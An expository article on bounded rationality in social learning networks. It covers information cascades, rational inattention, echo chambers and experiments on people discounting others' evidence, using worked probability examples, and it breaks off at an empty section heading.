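# Bounded rationality in networks: how inattentiveness, naive source attribution and prior bias affect collective decisions

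## How a group of rational people would pool what they know

Research on bounded rationality in networks studies groups whose members learn from one another and reason imperfectly. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s in opposition to economic theories that assumed people know all their options, foresee every consequence and work out the best choice however hard the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Simon wanted a theory of the rational behaviour that real organisms can manage with the information and computing capacity available to them. A network is the pattern of who observes or talks to whom, for example among the doctors of a hospital, the farmers of a village or the members of a committee. Economists use "social learning" to mean changing a belief because of what others say, do or experience.

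People depart from ideal reasoning in several ways when they learn like this. Inattentiveness means failing to notice, seek or process available evidence. Naive source attribution means assuming that what a person says rests only on their own evidence, when it may repeat what others said. Prior bias means letting an existing belief influence, more than it should, how one interprets new evidence.

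To say how much inattentiveness, naive source attribution or prior bias harms a group, we need to know how well the group would have done without it. Perfect reasoners won't necessarily pool everything they know and soon be right if they can see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them, so a group can fail even when nobody is biased.

A group's performance has three measures. Accuracy is the probability that the group's choice, or a typical member's, matches the truth. Speed is how fast that probability rises as more people decide or more time passes. Agreement is how far the members end up believing or doing the same thing. A group may score high on speed and agreement and still be wrong.

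### Adding up evidence

Suppose several doctors must each decide whether to prescribe a new treatment. They do not know the state, which is whether the treatment works. Their prior, or starting belief, is that it is as likely to work as not. Each doctor then receives one private signal, which is evidence that the others do not see directly, such as the results among her own patients. The signal is either favourable or unfavourable, and it is right with probability 0.7 whether or not the treatment works. Errors in different doctors' signals are independent.

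Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form in log-odds. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it is false. On that scale,

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [ P(signal if the claim is true) / P(signal if the claim is false) ]

so independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Even chances correspond to zero. A favourable signal adds log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in natural logarithms, and an unfavourable one subtracts the same amount. A doctor who knows of one favourable signal should believe in the treatment with probability 70%. Two favourable signals bring her to 84.5% and three to 93%, while one of each kind cancel exactly. Only the surplus of one kind over the other matters.

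### Eleven doctors vote

Suppose eleven doctors shared all their evidence. Each would count the signals and side with the majority, so they would be right whenever at least six of the eleven signals were right. The chance of that is 92.2%, and no method could do better with the same evidence.

A secret ballot does equally well without any discussion. If each doctor votes according to her own signal, the majority vote matches the majority of signals. Condorcet proved the first theorem about this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its conditions as a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are competent and independent. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 92% with eleven, and more than 99.9% with 101.

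The 92% figure depends mostly on the assumption of independence. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that independence and competence are in tension. Doctors who read the same journals, for example, know more but also make the same mistakes. The paper also rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because its premises lack justification. Still, 92% remains the ceiling for what eleven separate pieces of evidence can yield.

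### Eleven doctors in a line

If the same doctors decide one after another, each sees what her predecessors chose but not why. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently developed models of this kind. In both, everyone applies Bayes' rule without error and knows that the others do too. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a person whose evidence is exactly balanced tosses a coin.

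Ada decides first. She has only her own signal, so she prescribes if it is favourable and declines if it is not. Everyone after her can infer her signal from her choice.

Suppose Ada prescribes. Ben decides next, adding his own signal to hers. If his is favourable, he prescribes. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, his log-odds return to zero, and he tosses a coin. His choice is therefore a noisy indication of his signal. He prescribes with probability 0.85 if the treatment works (0.7 for a favourable signal, plus half of the remaining 0.3) and 0.65 if it does not.

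Cleo sees two prescriptions. Ada's counts for 0.85 and Ben's for log(0.85/0.65), about 0.27, for a total of 1.12. Her own patients can subtract at most 0.85, which would leave 0.27, a 57% chance that the treatment works, so she prescribes whatever her signal. The fourth doctor therefore learns nothing from her choice. That doctor is in the same position as Cleo and reasons the same way, as does every later doctor. This is an information cascade, in which people act alike whatever their own signals, so later people learn nothing new from their actions.

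If Ben had declined after Ada prescribed, Cleo would have known that their signals were opposite. She would have been back at even chances, and the process would have started again with her in Ada's place.

If the treatment works, Ada and Ben both prescribe with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, both decline with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and split with probability 0.21. In nearly one case in five, a wrong cascade is under way before the third doctor has looked at her own evidence. After a split, the next two doctors face the same chances, so the line eventually settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.195/0.79, or 24.7%, and on the right one with probability 75.3%. Either way the result is a herd, a run of identical choices that never ends.

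A doctor who chooses alone is right 70% of the time. Seeing the choices of ten predecessors raises that to about 75%, whereas an independent vote among the same eleven doctors would be right 92% of the time. The line looks much better on the other two measures. It has almost always settled by the time ten doctors have chosen (the chance that it has not is 0.04%), and every later doctor then makes the same choice, whereas an independent vote typically splits about eight to three. An onlooker who treated ten matching prescriptions as ten separate findings, an error economists call redundancy neglect, would be almost certain of a conclusion that has only a 75% chance of being right.

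Banerjee attributes the bad outcome to what he calls a herd externality. A person who joins the crowd reasons correctly and does the best she can for herself, but her choice doesn't reveal what she knows to the people behind her. In his example, a hundred people choose between restaurants A and B, with prior odds of 51 to 49 for A. Ninety-nine of them have signals for B, but the one with a signal for A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first, the prior tips her towards A, and all hundred eat there. He also shows that people who don't yet know their place in the line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

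The consensus is also fragile. If a hospital announced one extra unfavourable result, no more accurate than any doctor's own, the log-odds in a prescribing cascade would fall from 1.12 to 0.27, and the next doctor would go back to using her own signal. Better information can even make the group less accurate. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that if the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than the rest, everyone follows her. If Ada's signal is right 71% of the time, the whole line is right 71% of the time, down from 75% when her signal was no better than the others'.

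Much depends on how coarse the choices are. If each doctor announced an exact probability instead of yes or no, her successors could work out her signal, and the line would do as well as people who share their evidence. But a few more options may not help. The same survey adds a middle option to the 70% case and penalises errors by their squared distance from the truth. The first person then takes the middle whatever her signal, because its average penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.3 for following the signal. Everyone copies her, and the group learns nothing. With five options, the group does much better.

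Who sees whom matters in the same way. Someone who watches ten colleagues decide separately gets ten independent pieces of evidence, but may get only two if the colleagues watch each other. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) shows more generally that a more connected network need not transmit more information, because people who see fewer of their predecessors keep responding to their own signals.

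### When the line gets it right in the end

The doctors' signals never move the log-odds by more than 0.85. Economists call such signals bounded because there is a limit to how strong any one of them can be. Once earlier choices have pushed the public log-odds past that limit in either direction, no private signal can outweigh them. In the revised version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues derive from this a "Two-Signal Principle": under suitable conditions, the record of past choices never carries more information than two of the strongest private signals. Two 70% signals that agree give 84.5% confidence, which is the most that a line of any length can reach. It reaches that level if people who are torn follow their own signal rather than toss a coin, and wrong herds then occur 15.5% of the time instead of 24.7%.

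Signals are unbounded when, however strong public opinion is, someone will occasionally get evidence strong enough to outweigh it. Suppose each doctor's evidence is a score s between 0 and 1, with probability density 2s if the treatment works and 2 − 2s if it fails. A doctor who starts from even odds and gets a score of 0.99 should be 99% sure that the treatment works. Scores of 0.999 or 0.001 are also possible, but rare. Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that wrong herds can arise if and only if private signals have bounded strength. With unbounded signals, all but finitely many people in an endless sequence choose correctly, which is called asymptotic learning.

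The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the public log-odds settled at a finite value. Each new doctor would still have a fixed chance of receiving evidence strong enough to make her go against the record, so an onlooker would still learn something from her choice. An endless series of choices, all about equally informative, would make the onlooker certain, so the log-odds cannot settle short of certainty. Smith and Sørensen also distinguish herds from cascades. With unbounded signals every doctor might still dissent, so no cascade begins, but a herd still forms, meaning that from some point on nobody dissents.

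It is less clear how far this result applies in practice. According to the 2021 survey, no data could distinguish signals that are extremely strong but extremely rare from signals of limited strength, so whether real evidence is unbounded is partly a modeller's choice. The theorem also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. In the version that Smith and Sørensen published in 2000, people have different preferences, and beliefs may settle at a point where past choices give no one decisive evidence. Even people with the same preferences then keep splitting between two actions indefinitely, and the group's choices become neither accurate nor unanimous.

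Even where asymptotic learning holds, it can be very slow. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) uses a criterion that Rosenberg and Vieille proposed in 2019, under which learning is efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. Learning is inefficient in the line of doctors with scores between 0 and 1. Only finitely many doctors err in every run, but a few runs contain such long stretches of error that the average over all runs is infinite. Efficiency depends on how quickly very strong signals become rare. Learning from evidence with bell-curve noise is also inefficient, because strong signals are even rarer there. If everyone could see everyone's evidence, the expected number of errors would be finite for any informative signal, including the simple 70% kind.

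Brandl and colleagues then ask whether a planner could fix this by choosing what each person learns about earlier choices. No such policy works for a broad class of unbounded signals. Precise information about earlier choices keeps the current person from making mistakes, but it also makes her ignore her own signal, so the planner learns nothing from her. Vague information keeps her choice informative, but she makes mistakes more often.

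### Why large networks stay slow

Doctors make decisions repeatedly, so in a second family of models the same people decide in every round, receive a new private signal each time and see what their neighbours chose in earlier rounds. Each person's own signals are enough to reveal the truth eventually, so the remaining question is how fast people learn it. In the long run the chance of a mistake in round t shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r is the speed of learning. For a lone doctor whose signals are right 70% of the time, r is about 0.087, which cuts the chance of error by 8% a round. When doctors share their evidence, r grows in proportion to their number, so eleven of them cut the chance of error by 62% a round.

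When rational people see only one another's choices, they gain almost nothing from being in a larger group. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, studied groups whose members all observe one another and apply Bayes' rule in full, rather than averaging their neighbours' opinions as under the DeGroot rule. They found that, with normally distributed signals, four people who share their signals learn faster than any number who see only actions. The cause is an early consensus on the wrong choice. Typically every member soon holds private evidence that clearly favours the other choice, but each sees that the others have not switched and takes that as a reason not to switch, so it may be a long time before anyone does.

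Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, extended the result to people who plan ahead and to any network in which a chain of observation leads from each person to every other. With signals that are right 90% of the time, a thousand people who see their neighbours' choices learn no faster than ten who share evidence, so at least 99% of the information is lost. They explain this by the same logic as cascades. If other people's choices were very informative, everyone would rely on them and neglect their own signals. The choices would then add no new information, so they could never have become very informative.

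*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that the limit on learning speed holds for any rules of behaviour, so it does not arise from the strategic behaviour of rational people. At least one member of the network always learns no faster than (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy of a signal. For 70% signals this is 0.34, about 3.9 times the speed of a lone doctor, regardless of the network's size. Rational people in a connected network all learn equally fast, so the limit applies to all of them.

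Brandl also finds rules that come arbitrarily close to the limit in large networks. When everyone sees everyone else's choices, each person acts on her own signals as long as they clearly favour one side, and otherwise copies the most popular choice of the previous round. But any one person could learn faster by copying the majority every time, and if everyone did that, the majority's choice would stop carrying information.

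These results describe the long run, but a committee meets only a handful of times. The little evidence on early rounds is no more encouraging. Huang and colleagues computed exact error rates for ten rounds among people placed along a line, each seeing the neighbour on either side. In every round, their error rate was higher than that of five people who share signals. Harel and colleagues held the total amount of evidence fixed while the group grew, and found that in very large groups the first round of choices reveals nearly all that anyone will ever learn from the others.

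If people see their neighbours' signals as well as their choices, Brandl's bound on the speed of learning grows in proportion to the largest number of people whose signals any one person sees. A doctor who compares case notes with five colleagues may learn several times faster, but the size of the rest of the hospital doesn't affect the bound.

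## Inattentiveness to evidence and to other people

The doctors in the last section each received their own signal and saw every earlier choice without effort. A busy doctor can fall short of this in several ways. She may never look at what her colleagues prescribe. She may decide that going through her own patients' records isn't worth an evening. Or she may have the results on her desk and fail to take them in. These are all forms of inattentiveness, but they affect a group differently. Colleagues can still learn from a doctor who ignores them, because she acts on her own evidence, but a doctor who gathers no evidence has none to pass on.

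Inattentive people don't pay attention to evidence within their reach, whereas ignorant people can't reach it, and stubborn people have read and understood it but still won't change their minds. A hospital removes ignorance by publishing its results. Making them easier to read, or increasing the penalty for a wrong decision, should help the inattentive, but neither does much for the stubborn, or for people who give too little weight to evidence they have clearly seen.

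### The price of attention

Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003, treats attention as something people spend. A person decides how carefully to study a question by comparing the value of a better decision with the effort of reaching it. The usual measure of effort comes from information theory. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone is who gives a claim probability p:

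H(p) = − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.69 in natural logarithms at even odds, 0.61 at 70% and zero at certainty. The effort of studying is the expected fall in entropy multiplied by a number η, which is high for people who find attention hard. Only the resulting certainty matters, so an hour with the charts and a call to a specialist count as the same effort if they leave a doctor equally sure.

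Suppose a doctor starts at even odds and a correct decision is worth R to her. She chooses p, her chance of being right, to make R × p minus the cost as large as possible. A little more accuracy brings R and costs η times the log-odds of p, so she stops studying when

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = R / η

If R/η is 0.85, she stops at 70%. Doubling the stakes takes her to 84.5%, which requires more than three times as much attention. She never reaches certainty, because the attention needed for each further gain grows without limit. She chooses to remain uncertain and knows how uncertain she is.

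### Letting someone else do the work

A person who can see what others chose has a reason to spend less on information. Suppose a signal that is right 70% of the time now has a small price. Ada decides first, buys a signal and acts on it. Ben sees her choice and considers buying his own signal. With probability 0.58 it would agree with Ada's, and he would make the same choice she did. With probability 0.42 it would disagree and the two signals would cancel out, so either choice would be right half the time and he would lose nothing by copying her. He is right 70% of the time with or without his own signal, so Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that he won't buy one, however low the price. Cleo knows that Ben bought nothing, so she and everyone after her are in the same position.

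Accuracy stays at 70% along the whole line, compared with 75% when signals were free. Each follower is as accurate as she would be alone, without acquiring a signal of her own. But no one considers that acquiring one might help the people behind her.

The result is the same when people choose how hard to study, rather than whether to buy a signal of fixed quality. Under the entropy cost, anyone who studies at all stops at the same level of confidence, wherever she started. Ada stops at 70%. Ben has seen her choice, so he starts at 70% and has no reason to study.

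Free-riding is worse if Ben must study before he hears from Ada. For him, the effort of studying until he is 70% sure is as bad as losing 9.7 percentage points of accuracy, so he would be equally happy to be right 60.3% of the time without studying. Dasaratha and He (2026) prove in *Attention and Social Learning* that in such cases a person either studies as if alone and then ignores the other opinion, or does not study and follows it. If Ben expects to hear from a colleague who is right 61% of the time, he therefore does not study, and he is right 61% of the time instead of 70%.

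Copying can also leave a group less accurate than people who decide alone. Suppose a signal is right 70% of the time, 5% of reports about Ada's choice are wrong, and everyone after her hears the same report. Copying her is then right 68% of the time, and if a signal costs more than two points of accuracy are worth, nobody after her buys one. If each person instead sees only the choice of the person just before her, with the same error rate, errors accumulate. Ben is right 68% of the time, Cleo 66%, and the fourth person would be right less than 65% of the time if she copied. If a signal costs as much as five points are worth, she buys one and the decline starts again. In such a group, a person who disagrees with the majority is likely to be better informed than those who agree with it.

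*Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) reports an experiment in which players acted in sequence and could each buy a signal at a small price. In equilibrium only the first player buys and the others free-ride, but the players bought far more signals than that. To explain this, Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated how many steps of reasoning about other people the players used. They found only short chains of reasoning, with more mistakes at each further step.

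Ben's saving depends on such a chain. He has to trust that Ada bought a signal and acted on it correctly, and Cleo has to trust that Ben worked all this out. If Ben suspects that Ada picks the wrong option by accident one time in ten, her choice is right only 66% of the time, and a signal of his own would raise his chance of choosing correctly by four percentage points. Buying it may waste his money, but if he acts on it, the people behind him learn something from his choice.

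### When not looking helps the group

People who ignore others' choices can break a wrong cascade. Suppose again that signals are free and 70% accurate, but that one doctor in ten never looks at what the others did. Her colleagues know how common such doctors are but not who they are. In a prescribing cascade, every doctor who looks prescribes. Those who don't look follow their own signals, so 3% of all doctors refuse if the treatment works and 7% if it doesn't. Each further prescription adds only 0.04 to the public log-odds that the treatment works, while each refusal subtracts 0.85, because only a doctor with an unfavourable signal would refuse.

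A wrong cascade therefore eventually collapses, and almost all the doctors who look end up choosing correctly. In the long run 97% of choices are correct, up from 75% when everyone looks. This takes a long time because telling 3% from 7% requires a hundred or more choices. The result also depends on people knowing roughly how many of their colleagues don't look, a condition that Bikhchandani and colleagues take from work by the economist Aislinn Bohren.

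When looking at others' choices takes effort, people can choose independently without being careless. Suppose each doctor considers the effort of reading the record of past choices equivalent to losing ten points of accuracy. The first four don't read it, since even the fourth, with three earlier choices to read, would only rise from 70% to 78%. The fifth can combine four independent choices with her own signal and reach 84%, so she reads the record, and everyone after her does at least as well. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the early people in such a line "sacrificial lambs". The group's choices are more accurate than if reading took no effort, although the fifth doctor's 84% is equivalent to only 74% after subtracting her effort. If reading took too much effort, nobody would do it and everyone would stay at 70%.

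In *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (Song, 2015), people see their own evidence, then decide whether to pay to observe others' actions and whose actions to observe. Those with strong evidence don't pay, so their choices keep adding information to the record. Song finds that long-run accuracy can be higher when observing has a cost than when it is free, though learning the truth then takes a larger sample. Observing one recent predecessor can be enough when observing is free and signals are unbounded, but when it has a cost, that predecessor may have relied on their own evidence alone and been wrong. If some people's evidence is so strong that they wouldn't pay even to be told the answer, those who do pay approach certainty only if the number of people they can observe grows without limit.

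### Where scarce attention goes

People with limited attention also choose what to attend to, and other people's choices guide them. Suppose someone would study until she is 70% sure which treatment is better, and one treatment's popularity makes her 60% sure of it at the start. The entropy cost implies that she chooses the popular treatment 75% of the time. If she starts at 70%, she always chooses it without studying. *Social Learning and Selective Attention* (Caplin, Leahy and Matějka, 2015) applies the idea to markets in which buyers have different tastes. Buyers give popular products more attention but still check whether these suit them. Popularity therefore reinforces itself even though nobody copies blindly, and products that few people buy get little scrutiny.

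Scarce attention can also divide a group. Hu, Li and Tan (2022), in *A Rational Inattention Theory of Echo Chamber*, use the example of parents deciding between spoon-feeding a baby and letting it feed itself. Of two original news sources, one reports only if self-feeding is better and the other only if spoon-feeding is better. A parent who will spoon-feed unless convinced otherwise ignores the second source, since its news would not change what he does, and follows only the first. He also listens to parents who share his default, because they follow the same source and may pass on a report that he missed. Parents with the same default form an echo chamber in this way when preferences are strong, both camps are large and attention is scarce.

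In their model, a parent who gives an amount x of attention to a source catches its report with probability 1 − e^(−x), or 63% when x is 1. If he hears nothing, either spoon-feeding is better or he missed the report, so his confidence in spoon-feeding rises from 50% to 73%. Parents in the other camp, hearing nothing from their own source, become 73% confident in self-feeding. The two camps usually drift apart, even though no parent misreads evidence to protect a belief. Occasionally a parent catches a report and changes his mind completely.

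Hu and colleagues model an obvious remedy, making everyone see both sides, by merging the two sources. This dissolves the echo chambers, but parents then have more people to hear the news from secondhand, so they spend less time on the original source, and their welfare can rise or fall overall. Small differences in how much attention people have also grow into large differences in influence, because someone with slightly more time reads more, her friends turn to her, and they read less themselves.

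Sharing news takes even less effort than reading it. *Sharing Without Clicking on News in Social Media* (Sundar, Snyder et al., 2025) analyses more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time, people forwarded links without clicking on them. They did this more often when the links were politically extreme or matched their own politics, and partisans did it more than neutral users. Sundar and colleagues attribute the pattern to superficial processing of headlines and blurbs. Click counts can't confirm this explanation, however, and some people may have read the article elsewhere.

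A share tells other people little when many users share stories without reading them. Suppose that a quarter of users read a story first and share it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, while the rest share it unread with probability 0.5. Three quarters of shares are then made without reading, as on Facebook. A user shares the story with probability 0.55 if it is true and 0.45 if it is false, so seeing a share adds 0.20 to the log-odds that the story is true. A share by someone known to have read it adds 0.85, so it takes more than four independent shares by users who may not have read the story to provide as much evidence.

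If people check stories before repeating them, paying attention to one another makes the stories in circulation more likely to be true. In the model in *Social Attention and Information Transmission* (McAdams, 2025), people compare stories with private signals and pass on only those they keep. The more people listen to one another, the more often each story is checked, which makes listening more worthwhile. The process fails when some stories are so attractive that people keep them without checking them, because these stories crowd out the rest.

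### Choice or error

Rational inattention predicts that people make their mistakes where mistakes matter least. An experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) partly fits this prediction. Groups of eight had 20 rounds to guess whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Each round, every member drew a ball, which matched the urn's main colour 60% of the time, and a table on the screen showed everyone all the draws. The best strategy was to name the colour drawn more often, yet about 16% of participants chose wrongly in the second round, when they had only eight balls to count. Later mistakes were concentrated where the totals were close and a wrong answer lowered the expected payoff only slightly. But close totals are also harder to tell apart, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was saving effort on purpose.

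Some groups also saw one another's earlier guesses. These added no information, since everyone had already seen the draws behind them. Yet when the totals were close, participants picked the leading colour 79% of the time if they saw the guesses and 73% if they didn't. When one colour was well ahead, they mostly ignored the guesses. Participants who had miscounted could benefit from someone else's count by copying their guess. Agranov and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with only two players found no such benefit, so it may depend on having a larger group.

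Evidence that people choose how much attention to pay is weaker than it can look. In *Exploring Information Acquisition in Social Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 137 people pictures of red and blue balls and asked for the proportion of red. Estimates improved with more viewing time, as a theory of costly attention requires. The researchers also varied the payment, used some participants' data to estimate how much each amount motivated people, and predicted the spread of the other participants' estimates with an average error of 6.6%. This accuracy mostly shows that the two groups behaved alike. Participants were also paid for finishing, which gives a calculating person no reason to look longer.

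Dasaratha and He's experiment is a stricter test, because participants earned money for correct answers and the theory's predictions also concern other people's attention. In the first phase, 600 people recruited online saw grids of orange and purple balls, 115 of one colour and 110 of the other, and guessed which colour was more common. Each did this 20 times and could take as long as they liked. Half earned $1.25 for each correct answer and half earned $0.05. The better-paid group was right 69% of the time, against 63% for the other group, and spent 12 seconds longer on each grid, so stakes affect attention.

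Higher pay improves accuracy far less than the entropy formula implies. If pay is the only stake, multiplying it by 25 should multiply the log-odds of a right answer by 25, but the observed log-odds rose from 0.53 to 0.80, a factor of 1.5. Assuming identical participants, the formula fits only if each of them privately valued a correct answer at more than $2 on top of the pay. Dasaratha and He cite earlier work by Dean and Neligh, using the same kind of task, in which behaviour fitted rational attention with some cost but not the entropy cost.

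In the second phase, 393 new people judged the first group's work. Before they knew there were two pay rates, they guessed an average accuracy of 60% for the better-paid group and 57% for the other, too low in both cases. Once they had judged both groups, only 55% rated the better-paid group as more accurate, while 19% rated the two the same and 25% rated the better-paid group as less accurate. They then saw pairs of conflicting guesses, one from each group, and gave the better-paid person's guess more weight only 42% of the time. Only 22% did so in both of the conflicts they judged. People who counted balls more accurately themselves were more likely to see that pay mattered. Time spent on the tasks made no difference, so seeing this probably depends more on ability than on effort.

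These participants also studied grids of their own, knowing that they would afterwards see one earlier person's guess about the same coin toss, which had decided the main colour. They knew how much that person had earned for correct answers. Dasaratha and He derived two predictions for this task, and both failed. Participants paired with a better-paid person spent about six seconds longer on the grid, although the theory predicted that people would study less when they expected a more reliable opinion. Their own first guesses were no less accurate. About 20% of those who had spent at least ten seconds on the grid changed their answer when the other person disagreed, although the theory predicted that people who study would ignore the opinion that follows, since otherwise the study was wasted.

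Dasaratha and He offer several explanations. An unusual kind of attention cost could make it rational to study more when expecting a good opinion. If the cost of attention rises with time, a person might count for a while, then give up and defer to the other guess. People may also find it easier to weigh a guess after seeing it than to plan for one beforehand. Participants did switch somewhat more often when a better-paid person contradicted them, 28% of the time against 22%. The design may have contributed too, because those paired with better-paid people had also done two practice rounds at the higher rate and may have carried on working at that pace.

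A person can only weigh the cost of studying something if she suspects that it matters. Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, models people who notice and remember only what they already think is relevant. He imagines a student who meets professors mostly at work and other people more often at play. Everyone is friendly at play and nobody is friendly at work, so occupation makes no difference. The student always notices who is a professor but never thinks to notice the setting. In his example, the student comes to expect friendliness from 29% of professors and 62% of everyone else. More encounters won't correct this, because they keep matching what the student has recorded. If other students learned in the same way, sharing their observations would only make them surer, since none of them would have recorded where the encounters took place.

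## Giving too little weight to other people's information

A doctor can read her colleagues' results carefully and still give them too little weight. Suppose her own patients did badly on a new treatment, while two colleagues with equally good records report that theirs did well. Each favourable result adds 0.85 to the log-odds that the treatment works and her own subtracts 0.85, so if she started at even odds, she should now be 70% sure that it works. If she gives each colleague's result less than half the weight of her own, the two together can't outweigh it, and she declines to prescribe the treatment.

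People discount others' information when they give less weight to evidence someone else found than to equally good evidence they found themselves. When the doctor adds up the evidence in log-odds, she counts her own in full and multiplies a colleague's by a number w below 1. A 54% discount means w = 0.46.

Several other errors could lead her to the same decision. An overconfident doctor thinks her own evidence is better than it is. A distrustful one suspects that her colleagues are lying or misremembering. A condescending one thinks their evidence is worse than it is, for example that it is right 60% of the time rather than 70%. A doctor who neglects base rates gives too little weight to whatever she knew before the latest evidence, no matter who found it, so she seems to discount her colleagues' evidence whenever they report first. If the doctor sees only what her colleagues prescribed,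 she may also doubt that they acted sensibly on their results.

If a doctor gives too little weight to her colleagues' findings because of distrust or condescension, proof that they are honest and competent should correct this. If the cause is base-rate neglect, hearing from them last should make the bias favour their findings instead. Neither would help if she simply gives less weight to what she didn't find herself.

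### What cascade experiments show

Economists have run many laboratory versions of the line of doctors. Each participant gets a private signal, sees what earlier participants guessed, and earns money for guessing the state correctly. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 of these experiments. The average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although doing so pays at any odds better than even. When following others was the better choice, most players stuck with their own signal. According to an earlier version of the paper, players in those situations earned 53% of the possible payoff, little more than they would have earned by tossing a coin.

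Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected to the method in a comment, also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*. Weizsäcker had estimated how often a signal was wrong in a given situation by counting how often it was wrong in the recorded games. Some situations came up only a few times, so the counts partly reflect luck. The players knew how accurate the signals really were, but couldn't know how luck had affected the counts. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who understood one another perfectly but made random slips, and applied Weizsäcker's method to them. These players also seemed biased, going against their signals only when the chance of error reached 56% or 66%, depending on how often they slipped.

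They then repeated the analysis using the true accuracy of the signals and 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments. The threshold fell from 68% to 61%. Players followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, up from Weizsäcker's 44%, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when it was the better guide. A smaller bias remains. The comment also mentions a single experiment by the same three economists, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly vanished. Their finding that players who should have followed others earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid is less reassuring, because a coin toss would earn 77% if the best choice is right 65% of the time.

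Even a reliable measure of this bias wouldn't show what causes it. Base-rate neglect would produce the same pattern, because players usually receive their own signal last. Doubts about other players would also produce it, because players see others' guesses rather than the evidence behind them.

Foroughifar's *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) tested the role of such doubts. A coin toss selected one of two boxes of black and white balls, and 151 participants in Toronto guessed which box it was. In one part of the experiment they saw a ball from the selected box. In the other they saw the guess of someone who had seen such a ball. They failed to follow the ball 4.9% of the time and the guess 11.2% of the time, averaged over four versions of the second part. The rate was 14.5% in the basic version and 9.4% when the guess came from a computer that followed a rule the participants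 knew. When they saw both a person's guess and the ball that person had seen, they made about as many errors as when they saw only a ball.

Foroughifar concludes that people neglect others' choices because they are unsure how others choose. But the experiment can't show whether people discount the evidence itself. Each participant had one piece of evidence and started from even odds, so someone who gave another person's ball a tenth of its proper weight would still have chosen the box that the ball made more likely. Discounting can be detected only when people have to report how much the evidence changes their beliefs or weigh it against evidence of their own.

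### Sharing draws from an urn

In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) asked people for such judgements and removed the rival explanations step by step. An urn held 20 balls, of which 4 to 16 were red, with every number equally likely. Each round had two sets of one, five or nine draws, all made with replacement. Participants guessed the number of red balls and earned less the further their guess was from the truth.

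The first experiment took place in Chennai, India, with 500 adults who played in pairs of strangers. When a participant drew both sets herself, each red ball in the second set beyond the number of white ones raised her guess by 0.52 of a ball. Correct calculation would have raised it by about 0.72. When her partner drew the second set and they discussed it, her guess rose by only 0.24, or 54% less. Both partners earned the same amount from whichever guess the researchers picked for payment, so neither gained by hiding information. Each extra draw of her own in the second set added 3.31 rupees to her expected earnings, while each extra draw by her partner added 0.57 rupees.

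Poor conversation doesn't explain this result. The pairs talked for only 48 seconds on average and shared no information in 17% of conversations, but in another round the experimenter told each participant exactly what her partner had drawn. Sensitivity to the partner's draws fell to 0.07, 87% lower than for her own draws, and recovered to 0.28 once the partners had talked. The problem is therefore how people use what they hear. Base-rate neglect can't explain it either, because the partner's draws always came second and participants tended to give more weight to whatever came second.

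Someone who hears another person's draws from an experimenter might distrust the experimenter. In the second experiment, which had 292 new participants, some pairs sat side by side and watched each other draw, so they had no report to distrust. They were still 41% less sensitive to their partner's draws than to their own, even though drawing a ball takes no skill and they had no reason to think their own draws were better. The discount also appeared, at 53%, when participants learned their partner's draws before making their own. It was 43% when participants made no guess until they knew both sets of draws, but this is only weak evidence against a simple reluctance to abandon a first guess, because the estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero.

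The size of the discount is uncertain. In the second experiment, it was 87% after a discussion and 58% when the experimenter passed on the draws, almost the reverse of the first experiment. The pandemic stopped the second experiment well short of its planned 800 participants.

The discount was much smaller, at 17%, in the third experiment, which was run online with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain. It was 19% when identical animations showed both partners' draws, so presentation doesn't explain it. Doubling the payment made no difference, which suggests that people weren't just saving effort. Telling participants that their partner wouldn't be guessing also made no difference, so rivalry is an unlikely cause. The 77% of participants who said they had treated both sets of draws alike were still 15% less sensitive to their partner's. Those who recalled both sets perfectly discounted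 their partner's by 9%, though this estimate is only marginally significant.

In all these versions, participants had to act to get their own evidence, online by clicking to draw each ball. When the balls appeared without a click and only a label showed whose they were, the discount fell to 4%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Clicking had raised the weight on a person's own draws and lowered the weight on the partner's. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to evidence they act to obtain, which would make discounting partly a form of inattentiveness. Clicking may not be the whole cause, though. In their model that also accounts for the number of draws, people who hadn't clicked still gave their own draws a weight of 0.46 and their partner's 0.36.

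### Husbands and wives

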